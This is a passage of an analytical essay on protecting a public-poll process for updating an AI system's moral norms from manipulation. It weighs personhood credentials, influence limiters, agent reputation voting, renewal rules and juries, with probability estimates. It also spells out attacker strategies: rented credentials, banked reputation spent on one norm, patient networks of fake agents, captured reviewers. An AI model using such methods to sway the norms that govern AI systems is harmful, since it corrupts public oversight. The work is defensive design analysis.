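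Nobody yet offers such a credential on the scale a worldwide poll would need. The largest similar public project is the European Union's digital identity wallet, a phone app for official documents. Every member state must offer one by 24 December 2026, but citizens don't have to use it (Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets*, 2026). Two months before the deadline, only Italy, Greece and Denmark said they could meet it (El Español's *La cartera de identidad digital europea no llegará por Navidad*, 2026). With weeks to go, no national wallet had official certification, and one industry executive thought that meeting all the formal requirements could take until late 2027 (Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties*).

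These wallets may not protect privacy well enough for a poll on moral questions. Germany plans to launch its wallet in January 2027 without pseudonymous logins. A study for the national consumer federation also warned that services could combine their records to link a person's activity (Biometric Update's *Germany’s EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe’s implementation gap*), which Adler and colleagues' design rules out.

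The best-known private system, World ID, identifies people by scanning their irises. It comes from a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The company counted 18 million users in April 2026, about 0.2% of the world's population, and regulators in several countries, including Spain, Brazil and Kenya, have banned it or taken action against it (Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it*). World also lets banks recognise AI agents that act for verified people, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman’s biometric startup to help banks verify AI agents*. If a poll accepted such agents, its organisers could tell that each agent acted for a verified person, but not whether that person had chosen the agent's answer.

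An attacker could also rent credentials from real people. No published figures show what this would cost. World has given people cryptocurrency for enrolling, and a critic who runs another security company mentioned $40 in tokens as an example. If people would hand over a credential for one payment of that size, 751 credentials would cost about $30,000, which is less than the cost of two years of phone numbers.

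But someone might reveal the scheme. If each of the 751 people had a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of telling a journalist or the developer, at least one would do so in just over half of all months, and 24 months in a row without a disclosure would be practically impossible. The attacker could reduce this risk by hiding the purpose of the payments, as the Russian operators in Latin America apparently hid theirs from their own staff.

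Credentials offer the least protection against a government, which could issue them to citizens who don't exist. Adler and colleagues warn that a government could also withhold them from dissidents. They add that about 850 million people have no official identity document, and that some people may stop speaking freely if they fear being traced, even when nobody can trace them.

Excluding people who lack credentials can also change a result. Suppose a tenth of a group lacks the documents needed to get a credential, and 90% of those people support a change that 58% of the others support. Real support is 61%, but a poll of credential holders shows 58%, so the group fails. If the change concerned the treatment of undocumented people, the developer would have excluded the people most affected by it.

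### Limiting what each account can do

A developer who can't keep every fake out could limit the damage each one does. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), summarised a method for websites that recommend films, books or articles. Their influence limiter works on the predictions for one user at a time:

1. The site predicts how much the user will like an item and adjusts the prediction as other people rate it.
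2. It records how far each rating moved the prediction.
3. When the user rates the item, the site works out whether each of those movements helped or hurt, and updates each rater's running total.
4. On the next item, it limits each rater's influence so that the most harm they could do is their total so far plus a small allowance, c/n.

An account can therefore do at most c/n more harm than good, and n fake accounts together can do at most c of net damage, however long they keep going. If c is 1 and n is 1,000, a new account can do at most 0.001 units of harm, while one that has already improved predictions by 0.5 units can do at most 0.501.

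An attacker gains nothing here just by waiting, because influence comes only from having been useful. But the limit applies to the total across all items, so someone could earn credit on fifty harmless questions and use all of it on the one norm they care about. Jia Tan similarly used the trust built through two years of good work to plant a single backdoor.

The proof also requires the developer to choose n in advance, and it counts only the immediate effect of each rating, not how the rating might distort later predictions. Resnick and Sami showed that no useful recommender system can withstand an unlimited number of fakes.

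Step 3 is the hardest to apply to norms. A film fan eventually watches the film, but nobody later supplies the right answer on whether past drinking should count against a kidney patient. The developer could use the public's later approval instead, but the AI system may have influenced that approval.

The protection also limits honest raters, because the site discards some of the information they provide. The information lost per rater grows with log(n/c), so preparing for a million fakes instead of a thousand doubles the loss when c is 1. This may matter little to someone who rates for years, but it matters more to a new movement, whose members mostly have no record. If later public approval decides who was right, reformers ahead of their time will also look like poor judges for as long as the public disagrees with them.

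In *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, Christiano (2014) describes a community whose members get repeated opportunities to deal with one another, for instance by doing favours. Software adjusts how likely each pair is to interact according to how earlier interactions turned out. Christiano proved that the honest members end up doing nearly as well as if they had dealt only with each other from the start, even when most of the community is malicious.

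Let ρ be the most that anyone can gain or lose in one interaction, and k the average number of interactions per member. Each additional dishonest member can cause the honest members total losses of at most order ρk^(2/3). This limit grows with k, so it does not cap lifetime damage, but it grows more slowly than k. Eight times as many interactions allow four times the damage, so waiting still helps an attacker, but at a falling rate. No protocol can do better than order ρk^(1/2), because the honest members lose about that much before they have enough evidence to identify a dishonest one.

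The proof assumes that members can verify one another's identities and learn how each interaction went for them. Christiano says the bounds are "not tight enough to discourage" someone who can easily create false identities, and suggests that new members pay a deposit. A deposit large enough to deter a company would keep many poor people out.

Christiano also calls the protocol far from practical and estimates that each member might need tens of thousands of interactions. Someone who answered 20 questions a month would take more than 40 years to reach 10,000. The guarantee relies on letting groups with incompatible tastes separate, which is impossible if an AI system has one norm for everybody.

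A recent design for AI agents lacks even these guarantees. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes rules for deciding what to accept into a shared knowledge base. New agents have the minimum voting weight until they have taken part often enough and built a good reputation. Johnson calls this wait "a weak barrier for patient adversaries", because one operator can create thousands of agents and wait with all of them.

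Reputation doesn't solve the problem. Agents gain it when their votes match the final decision, which rewards honesty only if honest agents already hold most of the voting weight. Johnson acknowledges this circularity. An attacker can also keep accounts in reserve, because the formula discounts an inactive agent's good and bad marks equally and so leaves the agent's expected reputation unchanged.

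Johnson simulated 100 agents and found that 82.6% of accepted items were good under the tested rules, compared with 79.1% under a simple majority vote. With more hostile agents, the figures were 80.7% and 74.0%. But agents that built trust before exploiting it made up only 5% of the first population and 10% of the second, and the simulation never triggered the penalties for misconduct. According to Johnson, the rules can't detect a coordinated network whose members each follow them, and a competent patient attacker would probably use such a network.

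Hiding votes until voting closed produced the biggest improvement, more than eight percentage points, by stopping simulated agents from copying respected voters. It made no difference when Johnson replayed human ratings from Community Notes, where raters can't easily see one another's votes. For a norm poll, hiding votes would add little burden and no delay, but it wouldn't hinder an attacker who decides in advance how their accounts will vote.

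### Checking accounts and norms more than once

A waiting period is most useful if the developer keeps checking accounts, including old ones, until it ends. Honest movements then need protection from mistaken removals. If members could appeal, and the waiting period paused during the appeal instead of restarting, an error would delay a movement by weeks rather than years.

Every adjustment should be measured against the last version of the norm that won a full poll, so that small steps are counted together. Only another successful poll should reset that reference. An alarm for gradual drift isn't enough, because random variation can hide a slow attacker. Honest corrections also count towards the limit on total change, so after enough of them even a minor improvement would have to wait two years.

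Neither check removes a false change that has already passed. For that, each adopted change could expire after four years unless it passed the test again. The design of the renewal matters more than it might seem. Let b be the monthly chance that something breaks a run of support, whether a justified takedown or a mistake. The chance of at least one run of T clean months in a period of W months, for W between T and 2T, is

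(1−b)^T · (1 + (W−T)b).

The first factor is the chance that a given run stays clean. The run can start in the first month, which accounts for the 1, or after a break in any of W−T later months, where each break has probability b.

| Monthly chance of a break | Chance of renewal if the 24 months just before expiry must be clean | Chance if any 24 months in the four years will do |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (honest movement) | 62% | 91% |
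| 5% (careful attacker) | 29% | 64% |
| 20% (closely watched attacker) | 0.5% | 2.7% |

The strict version of renewal would cancel more than a third of honest reforms by accident. The flexible version is much fairer to them but stops only about a third of careful attackers, so norm updates still need scrutiny even when they have to be renewed.

A lower threshold would make honest changes harder to block but false ones easier to renew. At 60%, an attacker needs 751 accounts to renew the false change and 85 to block the honest one. At 50%, each task takes about 200 accounts, though those used for blocking still have to answer less often.

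Renewal also fails if living with the norm has changed people's minds. The developer could measure this effect by leaving a random tenth of users on the old norm until the first renewal and polling them separately. This would be hard to justify for kidney patients, whose chances would depend on which version their hospital received. Expiry also favours the old norm, which may never have passed a poll. A fairer renewal would ask people to choose between the two versions, with no advantage for either.

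### Who reviews the reasons?

None of these defences stops a campaign that changes minds with false claims. To stop one, reviewers have to examine the reasons for a change as well as the support for it. They could ask a random sample of supporters why they changed their minds, check the claims mentioned most often, and find out whether opponents had a fair hearing. They could also review a series of small proposals together.

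The arbiters in Johnson's protocol judge only whether a discussion was fair and free of manipulation, not whether its conclusion was right. This limits their power, but it would let through a change based on an honest mistake. Reviewers who judge the reasons for a change could catch the mistake, but they could also reject any reform they disliked by calling its arguments weak.

Whoever holds this power becomes a target. The developer's staff know the system best, but the company may profit from the norm. An elected board would be more independent, but a patient attacker could spend years getting people onto it, as Eostrix tried on Wikipedia. Three seats would be enough to control a board of five. The group that ran Croatian Wikipedia kept its posts for nine years.

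If a new jury is drawn at random for each decision, an attacker can't know in advance whom to cultivate. The weakness is again that the list jurors are drawn from may include fake identities. If 10% of the list is fake, the chance that fakes hold a majority on a 15-person jury is about one in 30,000, but if 27% is fake, the chance rises to almost 3%. Jurors would also need help from experts, whom an attacker might then target.

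Letting the jury delay a change would be less dangerous than letting it veto one. The jury could send a change back once, with published reasons, for another six months of polling. Britain's House of Lords has had a similar role since 1911, when it lost the power to block most bills outright. With this limit, someone who captured the jury could delay a change by only six months. But if the jury correctly identified a deceptive campaign, opponents would also have only those six months to persuade the public.

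### What each extra month costs

The British act of 1833 applied to about 800,000 enslaved people, so every month of delay meant another month of slavery for each of them. A waiting period has to prevent enough harm to justify such delays.

If an attacker faces a monthly takedown risk of q, adding a month to a requirement of T months lowers the chance that the first attempt succeeds by q(1−q)^T. When q is 5% and T is 24, that is about 1.5 percentage points, so the extra month stops about one attack in 68. It also delays every honest reform by at least a month. If attacks and honest reforms are equally common, the extra month is worthwhile only if a false norm does at least as much harm as delaying a reform by 68 months. If there are ten reforms for every attack, the harm must match a delay of 57 years. This calculation covers only first attempts, but it suggests that long waits are hard to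 justify unless false norms are very harmful or nearly permanent.

Better scrutiny makes a shorter wait possible. If scrutiny each month catches 20% of attackers and wrongly stops 2% of honest movements, an 18-month requirement delays an attacker by about 23 years on average and an honest movement by 22 months. Under a 24-month requirement, the honest movement would wait 31 months. The shorter requirement raises the attacker's chance of succeeding at the first attempt, but that chance is still below 2%.

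Keeping the rule secret would be a poor defence. Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, compares reputation systems that rely on secret algorithms to cryptography before it became a rigorous science. An attacker who didn't know the 60% threshold might aim for 65% to be safe, and need 1,145 accounts instead of 751. That is a modest obstacle, and past decisions would gradually reveal the threshold anyway. Secrecy would hinder honest reformers and outside checkers more than attackers.

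The developer can publish the thresholds, the waiting period and the scoring code while keeping secret whom it will invite next month and which tests for fake accounts it is using. Modern cryptography similarly combines a public method with a secret key. Outside auditors could inspect the secret parts under a duty of confidentiality, although attackers would have reason to target them too.

The ratings in the table are judgements based on the calculations and cases so far, since nobody has tested these defences on a norm update rule.

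| Defence | Waiting | Faking breadth | Small steps | Real persuasion | Cost to honest reformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random invitations | Strong with a sound list | Strong with a sound list | None | None | Chance failures unless samples are large |
| Personhood credentials | Strong, except against issuers | Strong, except against issuers and rented identities | None | None | Exclusion of people without documents; fear of being traced |
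| Influence limits | Moderate; attackers can save up credit | Moderate, up to a set number of fakes | Weak | None | Newcomers count for little |
| Scrutiny throughout the wait | Strong if it finds many campaigns | Strong if it finds many campaigns | None | None | Mistaken removals |
| Comparison with a fixed norm | None | None | Strong | None | Minor corrections may need a full poll |
| Expiry and renewal | Moderate with good scrutiny | Moderate with good scrutiny | Weak | Moderate if the effects fade | Reforms must win again, and opponents can block them |
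| Review of reasons | Moderate | Weak | Strong if reviewers see the whole series | Moderate against deception, none against honest argument | Delay, and abuse of power if someone captures the reviewers |
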